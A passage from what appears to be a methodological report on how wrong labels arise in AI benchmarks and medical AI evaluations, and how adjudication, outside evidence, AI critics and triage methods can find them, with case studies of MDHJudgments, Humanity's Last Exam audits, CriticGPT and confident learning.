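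Practice since then has been uneven. Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, examined the published evidence for 36 AI products that analyse eye images and have regulatory approval in Europe, Australia or the United States. For the 167 datasets that researchers used to measure diagnostic accuracy, the number of people who labelled the images was:

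| Graders | Datasets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One | 29 | 17% |
| Two | 43 | 26% |
| Three or more | 41 | 25% |
| Not specified | 54 | 32% |

Studies resolved disagreements between graders by discussion, majority vote, repeated rounds or referral to a senior clinician. Most studies (84%) described their graders, but often only by profession or with a phrase such as "experienced graders". The accuracy of two products is therefore hard to compare, because one may have been tested against a much stricter reference standard than the other.

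Some studies with a single grader called for adjudication only when the AI product and the grader disagreed. This can only raise the product's score, because every disagreement would otherwise count against the product and adjudication turns some into successes. If the product and the grader make the same mistake, nobody reviews the case and the mistake counts as a success.

### The MDHJudgments study

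In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) built the MDHJudgments dataset to examine what adjudication adds. They collected 541 chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases and split them into short passages at the line breaks. For 140 of the answers, the prompt was designed to make the chatbot include a factual error.

Twenty first-pass annotators looked for factual errors: eight medical professionals, six students training for medical professions and six AI researchers. At least two of them read each of 1,741 passages that contained a claim. They agreed on 77% of these passages, with an alpha of 0.15, but they all agreed that there was an error in only six.

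Cecil and Freedman then had an AI model, GPT-5, look for errors and assembled a pool of 834 passages for adjudication:

| Why the passage entered the pool | Passages |
|---|---|
| First-pass annotators disagreed | 402 |
| Only GPT-5 flagged it | 389 |
| An error was supposed to be there, but nobody flagged one | 35 |
| First-pass annotators flagged it and GPT-5 did not | 8 |

Two groups judged every passage in the pool. One consisted of 21 medical experts from the general practitioner category of Prolific, a recruitment platform, and the other of 156 people who had passed the platform's tests of fact-checking. The medical experts followed a version of judging first and reading afterwards:

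1. They read the passage and chose one of four labels: a major error that would hinder the patient, a minor error, no error, or unable to judge without research.
2. They read the comments from the first-pass annotators and GPT-5 and sorted them by topic, such as wrong numbers or missing information.
3. Those who had found no error or wanted more research judged the passage again, "assuming the comments are correct".
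4. They explained what was wrong with the passage or why they disagreed with the comments.

The fact-checkers also gave a first opinion and read the comments. They then had to find a relevant source, copy out the sentences that mattered, and say whether the evidence supported the passage and the comments.

| Result for the 834 passages | Medical experts | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 692 (83%) | 596 (71%) |
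| No error | 120 (14%) | 172 (21%) |
| Adjudicators split | 22 (3%) | 66 (8%) |

An individual first-pass annotator caught only 21% of the errors, measured against a reference that included the medical experts' decisions. The medical professionals caught the fewest, at 12%, compared with 22% for students and 37% for AI researchers. Students and researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on memory. This may explain the gap, although the three groups did not read the same passages.

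GPT-5's measured performance depended heavily on the choice of reference. When the reference included only labels on which all first-pass annotators agreed, 2% of the model's flags counted as correct. When the medical experts' decisions were added, 90% counted as correct, and the model had caught 71% of the errors. These last two figures are somewhat inflated because the model's own flags had contributed to the pool. In new runs of the same model, typically 82% of the flags were correct and the model caught 67% of the errors, still far more than an individual annotator did.

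The experts' total of 692 errors also calls for some caution. The share of their judgements that recorded an error rose from 65% at the first step to 85% after the comments. Nearly everyone who had wanted more research ended up recording an error, as did about a third of those who had first found none. This is unsurprising because the third step asked experts to assume that the comments were correct, which usually meant accepting the errors they described. The extra 20 points therefore depend on the comments being right, which the experts did not have to check.

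The experts' first judgements were not fully independent either, because the opening question told them that some reviewers had noticed issues with the passage, and because they could change their first answer after reading the comments. A stricter version would hide the reason for the review, lock the first answer and ask in the third step whether the comments are correct.

Part of the gap between the first pass and adjudication also comes from different instructions. First-pass annotators did not have to verify references, while the medical experts could count a nonexistent publication as a minor error. Still, 35% of the experts' first judgements recorded a major error, so the annotators had missed many major errors as well as bad citations.

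Comments can help an adjudicator catch an error they missed. In one case, a medical expert found nothing wrong with a passage that listed both Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis as causes of greasy stools. The expert then read GPT-5's comment that ulcerative colitis is limited to the colon and typically does not cause them. The expert agreed, explained that the body absorbs fat much earlier in the gut, and changed the label to a major error. Adjudication worked as intended here because the comment gave a reason that the expert could assess.

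Another passage said that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection, can cause long-term fatigue and dizziness. A fact-checker searched the websites of major hospitals, found no mention of this and labelled the claim a fabrication. The medical expert accepted it as a possible complication for some people. The two groups gave the same label on about 73% of the pool.

Cecil and Freedman also tried the method on MedExpert, an existing dataset of chatbot answers to health questions. GPT-5 flagged 65 passages that the dataset's annotators had passed, and medical experts found errors in 51 of them. The experts also reviewed 59 passages where the annotators had recorded an error but GPT-5 had not, and found no error in 27. Adjudication can therefore remove recorded errors as well as add new ones. Some of these changes reflect the study's broader definition of an error, so they don't mean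 the annotators were wrong by their own standard.

### How 81% agreement can give an alpha of 0.05

Two medical experts judged 114 of the passages in the pool. Both found an error in 90, both found none in 2, and they disagreed on the other 22. They agreed on 81% of the passages, but alpha was only 0.05.

Both numbers are right, because one label was again far more common than the other. Of the experts' 228 labels, 202 were "error", or 89%, so chance alone would produce about 80% agreement. In terms of disagreement, the observed rate was 19.3% and the rate expected by chance was 20.3%:

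alpha = 1 − 0.193 / 0.203 ≈ 0.05

The experts often agreed because they nearly always said "error". But when one expert found no error, the other agreed only about 15% of the time, so a single expert's "no error" on a passage from this pool is weak evidence that the passage is correct.

Both numbers depend heavily on how the study selected the pool. It left out the passages that nobody had doubted, where two experts would most easily agree that there was no error. If the same experts had also judged 114 of those passages and agreed that every one was correct, agreement would have risen to 90% and alpha to about 0.80, although the experts would have been no better at judging the doubtful passages. The 81% agreement and the alpha of 0.05 therefore don't measure how consistently physicians judge chatbot answers in general.

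The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval for alpha from −0.12 to 0.27, because it depends heavily on the 24 passages in which at least one expert found no error. The fact-checkers agreed less often, on 67% of 203 passages, but their alpha was higher, at about 0.15. They used "no error" more often, so less of their agreement was due to chance.

### Finding doubtful items and deciding them

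Adjudication involves two separate jobs, first finding the items that might be wrong and then deciding whether they are. Finding them requires wide coverage, and a false alarm takes up only some of the adjudicator's time. Deciding requires expertise, evidence and independence from the earlier labels.

Several imperfect reviewers can find possible errors better than one. If Cecil and Freedman had sent only the annotators' disagreements to adjudication, they would have left out the 389 passages that only GPT-5 flagged. But GPT-5 could not have replaced the annotators, since it did not flag about 170 of the passages in which medical experts found an error. The pool also included 35 passages that should have contained a deliberately introduced error but that neither the annotators nor GPT-5 had flagged. An ordinary project, which does not introduce errors deliberately, would not have checked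 those passages again.

The main limit of adjudicating only disagreements is that unanimous errors never reach the adjudicator, as in the earlier example of experts with a shared blind spot.

When graders in eye screening agree, the eyes are mostly healthy. *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, a Polish study, had three retina specialists grade both eyes of 335 patients. All three agreed on both eyes of 110 patients, and nearly all of these final grades were "no retinopathy". The specialists disagreed about 34 of the 36 patients whose final grade was worse than mild, so reviewing every disagreement would have covered almost all the known serious cases. But a patient whose disease all three specialists missed would have counted as healthy, so the study cannot measure how often this happened. Only the 28 eyes on which the graders disagreed completely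 went to adjudication.

The solution is to send adjudicators a random sample of agreed items as well. In one Chinese study listed in *Test accuracy of artificial intelligence-based grading of fundus images*, a senior supervisor settled disagreements, and the project also had a random 20% of all gradings reread.

Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues measured how much such a sample can matter. Their main analysis accepted the grade whenever the AI system and the human grader agreed on it. The specialists also adjudicated 1,250 of these agreed images, about 5% of the total, and overturned roughly 4% of the decisions on whether the disease was moderate or worse. The researchers then estimated what the results would have been if the specialists had adjudicated every image:

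| Detecting moderate or worse disease | Agreed grades accepted | Estimate if all adjudicated |
|---|---|---|
| Human graders: sensitivity | 73.4% | 61.1% |
| Human graders: specificity | 98.0% | 95.9% |
| AI system: sensitivity | 96.8% | 86.2% |
| AI system: specificity | 95.6% | 93.4% |

The share of moderate or worse cases that the AI system missed rose from about 3% to 14%. A low error rate among agreed images can have this effect because agreed images greatly outnumber both the disputed images and the diseased ones. The adjusted figures are rough, since the sample contained only 75 images that both the AI system and the human grader had rated moderate or worse.

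## Checking labels against evidence outside the panel

The retina specialists in the Thai study regraded images that everyone had agreed on, which brought the reference labels closer to what retina specialists believe. If the specialists all misread the same kind of image, more regrading would not reveal the error. Finding it requires outside evidence, which is support for a label that does not come from the panel's opinion.

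### What each kind of evidence proves

The table lists five kinds of outside evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence for a label | What it shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A cited source | Someone published the claim | The source is mistaken, out of date or about a different case |
| An independent solution | A second person got the same answer without seeing it | Both made the same mistake |
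| A calculation or program run | The answer follows from these inputs and this method | The inputs or the method do not fit the question |
| A later outcome | What happened in this case | Someone measured it badly, or it does not bear on the label |
| A formal proof | The conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | The formal statement does not match the question |

A cited source is the easiest kind of outside evidence to check. For the constipation answer, a paediatric guideline on giving water to infants would do. The checker has to find the relevant sentence and make sure it covers the case, since a rule about "young children" may not apply to a four-month-old. Two sources count as one if both were copied from a third. Failing to find a source is even weaker evidence, as the dispute over Rocky Mountain spotted fever showed.

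An independent solution comes from someone who works through the question without seeing the answer. How much a match proves depends on how easily two people could make the same mistake. Suppose 15% of a benchmark's answers are wrong, and the solver matches 80% of the correct ones:

| How often the solver matches a wrong answer | Chance that the answer is wrong despite a match |
|---|---|
| 2% (a number with many possible values) | 0.4% |
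| 20% (a yes-or-no question) | 4% |
| 80% (a trap that catches most people) | 15% |

With a trap like that, a match is no evidence that the answer is right, because the solver matches wrong answers as often as right ones. A mismatch is a reason to recheck the answer, but not to change it. Even when the answer is a number with many possible values, the benchmark's answer is wrong in only 46% of mismatches.

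A calculation is harder to dispute than an opinion because anyone can repeat it. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rechecks a large exam benchmark for AI models and gives several examples of such checks. In one mathematics question, the official answer was a formula in n for the size of a space. Calculating the size for the first few values of n showed that the formula was wrong, and the correct one is n(n + 1)/2.

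A calculation can also be correct but answer a different question from the one asked. Another item asked for the lowest cost of combining two database tables without storing any intermediate results. The official solution first shrank the tables by filtering them, which the question did not allow. Checking an answer by running a program has the same weakness, because a faulty repair can pass a software test that never runs the broken part.

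One of the corrections by Zhai and colleagues is debatable. In speculative decoding, one AI model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it piece by piece. The question was how often the second model accepts the draft if both are the same model. The official answer was less than 100% of the time, because chips round numbers slightly differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is right in theory. But an engineer who ran the test on real hardware might well see slightly less, which would support the original answer.

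A later outcome, such as a biopsy result, shows what was true of a particular patient, but it can mislead if the needle misses the tumour or the pathologist misreads the sample. If doctors biopsy only the skin lesions that a dermatologist flagged, the results can reveal false alarms but won't show which cancers the dermatologist missed. Outcomes are also poor evidence for judging advice. If giving young infants a little water seriously harms one in 200, the other 199 outcomes would seem to support labelling that advice "safe".

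A formal proof leaves the least room for error. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a small program can check every step. Such proofs now cover some of the hardest problems in mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Lean formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which bears on how prime numbers are distributed.

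A proof that Lean accepts is valid, but it may not answer the original question, because someone had to translate that question into Lean first. For example, the answer to "How many real numbers x satisfy 1/x = 0?" is none, because 1/0 is undefined and 1/x is nonzero for every other x. However, Lean's standard mathematics library defines 1/0 as 0 for convenience, so a direct translation has exactly one solution, x = 0, and Lean will accept a proof of that. A benchmark that used this result would have a wrong answer even though the proof is correct.

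The formal statement of an exam question may have only one reader, rather than the many mathematicians who will read that of a famous theorem. A sensible check is to have a second person translate the Lean statement back into ordinary language without seeing the original question, then compare the translation with the original. Testing the Lean statement on a few easy or extreme cases, such as x = 0, also helps.

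Most expert labels cannot be proved. For example, nobody can derive from axioms that water is dangerous for infants. The practical rule is to use the strongest evidence the question allows and record what kind of evidence it is, so that users can tell a proved answer from one that rests on a single paper.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Zhai and colleagues rechecked Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark released in early 2025 by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Leading models were scoring above 90% on older exams, so the organisers wanted questions at the limit of human expertise. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

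*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes a set of questions supplied by nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. Each question came with a short answer and a written solution. The best 50 questions won $5,000 each and the next 500 won $500 each. Anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper.

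A question went through these steps:

1. The contributor tried it on several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1. A question with an exact answer had to defeat all of them, and a multiple-choice question all but one.
2. One to three reviewers with a graduate degree in the field scored it and suggested improvements.
3. Organisers and trained reviewers approved or rejected it.

The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts at the first step. About 13,000 questions got through, and reviewers narrowed these to 6,000 candidates. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the first public version had 2,700 questions, and later cleaning left 2,500.

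*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) allowed reviewers three to five minutes per question and did not require them to verify an answer if that would take more than five. Reviewers concentrated on whether the question was clear, hard and suitable for automatic marking. Many official answers therefore relied on the word of one contributor, who stood to gain money and a publication from the question.

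Five minutes is not enough to solve a problem meant to challenge experts. If an expert charged $100 an hour and needed two hours per question, checking the final 2,500 by solving them would have cost $500,000, as much as all the prizes together. Half the prize money would still have been better spent on checking at least the winning questions than on a second tier of 500 awards.

The organisers tried to find the errors afterwards. Until March 2025, a "bug bounty" rewarded people who reported faults, and Scale AI aimed it at issues that were harder to notice. The organisers also looked for questions that a model could answer only with web search, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. This made the exam harder to cheat on, but it also removed some of the questions whose answers were easiest to confirm.

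Before the release, students from leading US universities fully solved two samples of 200 questions each. Organisers, contributors and students discussed each apparent error until they agreed. The organisers used the first sample to find common faults and removed similar questions elsewhere. They used the second to estimate that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the official answers. With 200 questions, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points.

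### Keeping only the questions that models fail

Keeping only the questions that AI models fail makes an exam harder, but it also raises the share of questions whose official answers are wrong. A model that answers one of these questions correctly will nearly always be marked wrong, so the question is kept.

Suppose contributors draft 10,000 questions and 5% of the official answers are wrong. Models match 90% of the sound answers and 3% of the wrong ones:

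| | Sound answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted | 9,500 | 500 |
| Models match the official answer, so the question goes | 8,550 | 15 |
| Models fail, so the question stays | 950 | 485 |

The exam now has 1,435 questions, and 485 of their answers (34%) are wrong. The error rate rose because the filter removed most of the questions with correct answers and almost none of those with wrong answers, not because contributors were more careless than before.

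Better models increase the share of wrong answers in the exam, from 9% when they match half of the sound answers to 84% when they match 99%. A quick review does not help much. If reviewers catch 30% of the wrong answers and discard nothing else, a 34% share of wrong answers falls only to 26%.

In HLE, roughly one attempt in five (13,000 of 70,000) produced a question that the models failed. If 2% of the attempts had a wrong answer and 97% of those got through, about 1,360 of the 13,000 questions, or 10%, would have been wrong. If 5% had a wrong answer, the share would have been 26%. These figures are only rough illustrations, because the 70,000 may include several tries at the same question and nobody knows how many had errors. The organisers also encouraged contributors to adjust a question when a model got it right for bad reasons. Each adjustment can introduce an error, which reliably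 makes every model fail.

The concentration can be extreme, as in MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam on which leading models score very highly. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Yue and Vance ran 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions. The 63 wrong answer keys they found affect only 1.2% of all the questions but 91% of the disputed ones. A "hard" version of MMLU built from the disputed questions would therefore consist almost entirely of questions with wrong answer keys.

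A project can keep the filter if it adds a check that does not depend on models failing. A second expert could solve each surviving question without seeing the answer. The project would then pay the prize only after the two answers match or the contributor has explained the difference.

### The FutureHouse audit

In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of HLE's 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. Its literature-search agent, Crow, looked for published evidence on each answer, and independent experts also assessed the answers. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, and the other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse's more exact figure for contradicted answers was 29 ± 3.7%.

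One question was which noble gas was rarest on Earth in a particular year. The answer depends on whether artificial elements count, which is a matter of convention. FutureHouse called such items "gotcha" questions.

HLE's organisers responded with their own review of a biology, chemistry and health subset that FutureHouse had proposed. They found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The estimates differ partly because each counts something different:

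| Estimate | What counts as a fault | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse, chemistry and biology | Published evidence contradicts the answer | 29% |
| HLE's organisers, biology, chemistry and health, one dissent | At least one expert objects | 25% |
| HLE's organisers, same subset, full review | Several experts review the question and the contributor can reply | 18% |
| HLE's organisers, all subjects | Students solve the question, then discuss differences with the contributor | 15.4% |

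The rule about dissent accounts for 7 of the 11 percentage points between 29% and 18%. If each of three experts wrongly objects to 3% of sound answers, at least one of them will object to nearly 9%, so counting every objection inflates the error rate. But a lone dissenter can be right. The organisers report that one reviewer sometimes found an important piece of information, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed.

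The contributor's reply can move the figure in either direction. A contributor may produce evidence that the reviewers did not know about, or may talk them out of a valid objection. The latter seems a real risk when the reviewers have less experience than the contributor, though the organisers do not report how often anyone changed their mind.

The two groups also disagree about what makes an answer right. Some HLE questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which may be unpublished. FutureHouse's method would count such an answer as contradicted if older papers suggest otherwise, while a review with the contributor present might accept it. The contributor may well be right, but an answer that nobody else can verify does not belong in an answer key, because a model that gives a different answer could not fairly be proved right.

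Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible of the listed options. The organisers complain that outside reviewers looked for sources on the question without its options, instead of comparing the options. The objection is fair, because an answer can be the best of five without being literally true.

Both groups had an interest in the result, since FutureHouse makes the kind of tool it used for the audit and the organisers were defending their own benchmark. Reports also overstated the finding. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* calls the answers incorrect or misleading, but a paper that contradicts an answer can itself be mistaken. Even by the organisers' lower figure, a model with perfect knowledge of biology and chemistry would score only about 82% on these questions.

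### HLE-Verified

Zhai and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Alibaba checked the problem, the final answer and the reasoning separately for all 2,500 questions. Separate checks matter because the parts can fail independently. For example, a correct answer may come with a muddled explanation, or a problem with a careful solution may leave out a necessary condition.

In the first stage, outside experts judged each part of a question valid or invalid. Several AI models also tried each question eight times, and the project compared their answers with the official one. Internal reviewers then decided whether to keep the question. They required positive evidence that both the problem and the answer were sound, so a question did not pass just because nobody could fault it. They kept 668 questions unchanged.

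The second stage dealt with questions that seemed repairable:

1. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections, first to the problem, then to the solution and finally to the answer.
2. AI models suggested further corrections and checked the proposals for consistency.
3. Internal experts chose or combined the proposals, changing as little as possible and keeping what the question was meant to test.

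This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 went into an "uncertain" set, each with a note on what made it uncertain and what expertise might settle it.

Only 27% of the questions were kept unchanged, but the other 73% did not necessarily have wrong answers. Many of the 689 questions marked uncertain (28% of the total) may be fine. The repair stage covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so doubtful questions in engineering or the humanities were generally marked uncertain. Many of the revised questions had faults only in the reasoning, which does not affect a model's score. Others had faults in notation or formatting, which made up about 95% of the faults in computer science problem statements.

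The published scores allow a better estimate of the share of questions changed. Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revision, and reported separate results for the questions whose problem or answer they had changed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.0 percentage points on the changed questions and by 9.95 points overall. Since the unchanged questions should add nothing to the overall gain, the changed ones must make up about 9.95 / 38.0 = 26% of the total. Most of the other models' scores give nearly the same figure.

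The 26% figure is an approximate share of wrong answers, because it includes questions where only the wording changed and leaves out any wrong answers still in the uncertain set. Claude Opus 4.6 had already matched the official answer on 20% of the changed questions, which suggests that some of those answers were right.

The table shows four of the seven models with published scores. The last column is calculated from the 26% estimate:

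| Accuracy | All questions: before → after | Changed questions: before → after | Unchanged questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 19.0% → 48.9% | about 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 14.4% → 52.5% | about 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 7.9% → 47.5% | about 32% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% → 29.0% | 8.3% → 43.1% | about 24% |

All seven models gained between about 8 and 12 points overall. Their order did not change, so the errors had distorted the scores much more than the ranking. The errors had also made the models look more overconfident than they were, because a model that was sure of a correct answer counted as confidently wrong.

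After the revision, Grok did far better on the changed questions than on the others, as expected from the selection effect. A question with a sound answer got into HLE only if it was hard for the models of the time, but an easy question could get in if its answer was wrong. Correcting the wrong answers would therefore leave some easy questions among the changed ones.

AI models also helped to propose and check the corrections, so some of the gain may come from new answers that match what models tend to give. Zhai and colleagues stress that experts made the final decisions, but their published materials include instructions for an AI model to act as "final adjudicator" between three proposed repairs. Their procedure also gives the original contributor no chance to reply. Having an independent expert solve a random sample of the changed questions, without seeing the original or corrected answers,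 could show how much of the gain is real.

HLE's organisers now maintain a corrected version called HLE-Rolling. Scale Labs reports that the September 2026 release followed a year of internal checks and feedback from outside experts. The organisers also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a reserve. If "easy" means models answer them correctly, replacing them brings back the selection effect on a smaller scale, unless somebody has checked the replacements more carefully than the originals.

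The top model on Scale Labs' leaderboard for the original HLE scores 54.8%. If 15.4% of the official answers are wrong and the model never gives any of those wrong answers, it correctly answers 54.8 / 84.6, or about 65%, of the remaining questions.

### Judgements with no outside evidence

Some judgements can't be checked against a biopsy or a proof, such as whether an answer is too blunt for a frightened parent, or whether sending a constipated child to hospital is out of proportion to the risk. Phan and colleagues avoided the problem by excluding subjective and moral questions from HLE. The developer of a medical chatbot can't exclude them, because tone and proportion are part of good advice.

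But such judgements usually rely on facts, which a project can check. One physician might call the hospital advice disproportionate because constipation in children is rarely dangerous. Another might call it proportionate because the user mentioned green vomit, which can mean a blocked bowel. The project can look up how often constipation in children has a serious cause and reread the conversation for any mention of green vomit. If a physician's reason rests on a factual mistake, the project should correct it and ask the physician to judge again. The original label may still be correct, since people sometimes give a bad reason for a sound judgement.

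Claims about tone often contain a prediction. If a physician says that a blunt warning will make parents ignore the advice, the project can show a blunt and a gentle version to two groups of parents and ask what they would do next. This tests whether the warning works, but it does not settle how much distress is acceptable to make a warning slightly more effective.

Consistency across cases is the other thing to check. The project can give a physician two versions of a case, several days apart, that differ in one detail:

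- If the detail is irrelevant, such as whether the mother or the father is asking, the label should stay the same.
- If the new detail makes the child's condition more dangerous, the physician should not now call the same hospital advice more excessive.

Comparisons allow a similar test. A physician who finds answer A kinder than B, and B kinder than C, should not find C kinder than A. Someone who tossed a coin for each comparison would produce about ten such circles in 40 sets of three answers. A physician who produces only one or two in 40 sets is applying a fairly stable standard, though perhaps one that few patients or colleagues would share.

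An inconsistency does not show which of the two labels is wrong. The physician should see both cases side by side and either change one label or explain why the cases differ. Sometimes the physician will give a good reason that the written standard left out, and the project can add it.

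## Using AI models to find wrong labels

Experts cannot recheck every label, and a random audit corrects very few errors. In triage, an AI model checks every label cheaply and picks out the ones most likely to be wrong, so that experts can spend their time on those.

### Labels that a trained model finds improbable

One approach is to train a model on the project's own labels and look for labels that the model finds improbable. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a method that needs only the recorded labels and a model's predicted probabilities:

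1. Split the items into several parts. Train the model on all but one part, have it predict the labels of the part left out, and repeat until every item has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
2. Set a threshold for each label. For "unsafe", this is the average probability of "unsafe" that the model gives to items labelled unsafe.
3. For each item, find the labels whose probability reaches their threshold. If several do, take the most probable one. If it differs from the recorded label, flag the item. If no label reaches its threshold, leave the item out.
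4. Count the flagged items for each pair of labels and scale the counts up to cover the items left out. This estimates how many labels are wrong.

The separate thresholds matter when one label is rare. Suppose the average probability is 0.90 for "safe" but only 0.40 for "unsafe", because the model was trained on few unsafe answers. One answer labelled "safe" gets a probability of 0.55 for "safe" and 0.45 for "unsafe". A rule that picks the more probable label would keep "safe". Confident learning flags the answer, because 0.45 is above the threshold for "unsafe" and 0.55 is below the threshold for "safe".

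The method assumes that the chance of a labelling error depends only on the item's true label. That is reasonable for photos, where annotators confuse leopards with jaguars much more often than with bathtubs. The assumption fits expert labels badly, because experts' errors tend to cluster on particular topics. Suppose 50 chatbot answers recommend water for young infants. Physicians who treat adults labelled 45 safe, and a paediatrician labelled the other five unsafe. The model learns that such answers are about 90% likely to be safe, so it flags the paediatrician's five correct labels and none of the 45 wrong ones. Leaving an answer out of the training data when predicting its label does not help, because most of the other answers have the same wrong label.

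*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found a mismatch between the label errors that confident learning flags and those that people recognise, even on CIFAR-10, a set of small, simple photos in ten everyday categories.

Confident learning is best at finding isolated slips, such as a physician clicking the wrong button, in projects with thousands of labels. It can also reveal faults in the list of categories. In the photo dataset ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 pictures of missiles had the label "projectile". A missile is a projectile, so the problem is that the two categories overlap.

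### Items that strong models keep failing

A project can also run strong models on its items and check those where the models' answers repeatedly differ from the labels. The models don't need to be trained on the project's labels, but this method can't distinguish a hard item with a correct label from an easy item with a wrong one.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 15 models answered 305 multiple-choice questions. All of them missed five questions, and at most three models got another 22 right, so checking these 27 would cover 9% of the questions. The paper gives a likely cause for each of the ten hardest:

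| Likely cause of failure | Questions |
|---|---|
| The question relies on a document that the models did not receive | 2 |
| The right option is "both" or "none" | 2 |
| The question depends on fine, recent or case-specific detail | 2 |
| The ruling is too recent for the models' training data | 1 |
| The question is ambiguous | 1 |
| Legal doctrine is contested | 1 |
| The item is flawed | 1 |

The paper counts only one of the ten questions as flawed. That question had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)", and it had passed a review in which experts and a legal assistant edited 93% of the questions at least once. The count seems too low, because nobody can answer a question about a missing document, and a question that is ambiguous or concerns contested doctrine may not have a single right answer. Including those, half of the ten needed attention.

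The share of disputed questions with wrong answer keys was much higher on MMLU, at 63 of 69. This is probably because leading models can answer nearly all MMLU questions, so few questions with correct keys are disputed. Repeated failure is a strong sign of a wrong label only when we would otherwise expect the models to succeed.

### Critiques written for the reviewer

Reviewers who are given only a list of suspicious items still have to work out what might be wrong with each one. In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to provide that explanation. Given a question and an answer, it quotes passages from the answer and comments on the suspected problem in each.

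To train CriticGPT, a model that critiques code, OpenAI needed code with known bugs. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors were also asked to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would get high ratings. The raters were more consistent because they knew where the bug was and could see which critiques had found it.

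CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors reviewing the code alone. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular code libraries. When the errors were ChatGPT's own rather than inserted, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

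CriticGPT checked answers that a first annotator had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

These figures come from two different groups of answers, so they do not show that reading a critique makes a reviewer four times as good at finding errors. Suppose a second contractor would downgrade 60 of 1,000 "flawless" answers without help. If CriticGPT picked out 200 answers that included 48 of those 60, contractors would downgrade 24% of them even if nobody read the critiques. Some of the gain could also come from critiques that persuaded contractors of problems that were not real. Giving half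 of the reviewers the same selected answers without critiques would separate the effect of selection from the effect of reading the critiques. Checking the disputed claims would show which objections were right.

Invented problems are the main weakness of the method. A longer critique is more likely to include the real bug, but also false claims and trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues adjusted this balance by generating 28 critiques of each answer and choosing among them using a score with a bonus for each passage criticised. A larger bonus led to longer critiques that contained more real bugs but also more invented problems. The researchers did not know which bonus would produce the best training data. For triage, the best balance depends on who reads the critiques, because a false alarm takes some of a careful expert's time but may lead a hurried one to change a correct label.

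Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques produced more thorough ones than contractors working alone, with fewer invented problems than CriticGPT alone. The edited critiques were no more thorough than CriticGPT's originals. Contractors often deleted comments but added new ones less often, so a bug that the model missed was likely to be missing from the edited critique too.

CriticGPT worked on short pieces of code and could not run them. Newer general-purpose models can write useful critiques without CriticGPT's special training, as GPT-5 did for the passages in MDHJudgments that no annotator had flagged. Developers also use models to check long records of work.

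For Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, an AI auditor looked for ten kinds of fault in discussions between AI models playing medical specialists. The researchers compared its verdicts with the majority view of three medical experts on 400 cases:

| | Experts found the fault | Experts did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditor flagged it** | 152 | 48 |
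| **Auditor did not flag it** | 6 | 194 |

The auditor appeared to catch about 96% of the faults, but the researchers had deliberately chosen 200 cases that it flagged and 200 that it did not, which makes missed faults look rarer than they are. Suppose the auditor flags a certain fault in only 5% of 10,000 cases. At the rates in the table, 380 of the 500 flags are right, but 3% of the 9,500 unflagged cases, or 285, also contain the fault, so the auditor catches only 57% of the faults. Any project that tests a triage tool on equal numbers of flagged and unflagged labels risks the same overestimate.

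### SWE-bench Verified

The software benchmark SWE-bench shows what several rounds of human and AI checking can find in the same kind of data. Each task starts from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the request and the code from before the developers addressed it, and must write the change. The model succeeds if its change passes a set of hidden tests. Some tests should fail on the old code and pass after a correct change, and others check that the change broke nothing else. The tests act as the answer key, so a faulty test is a wrong label.

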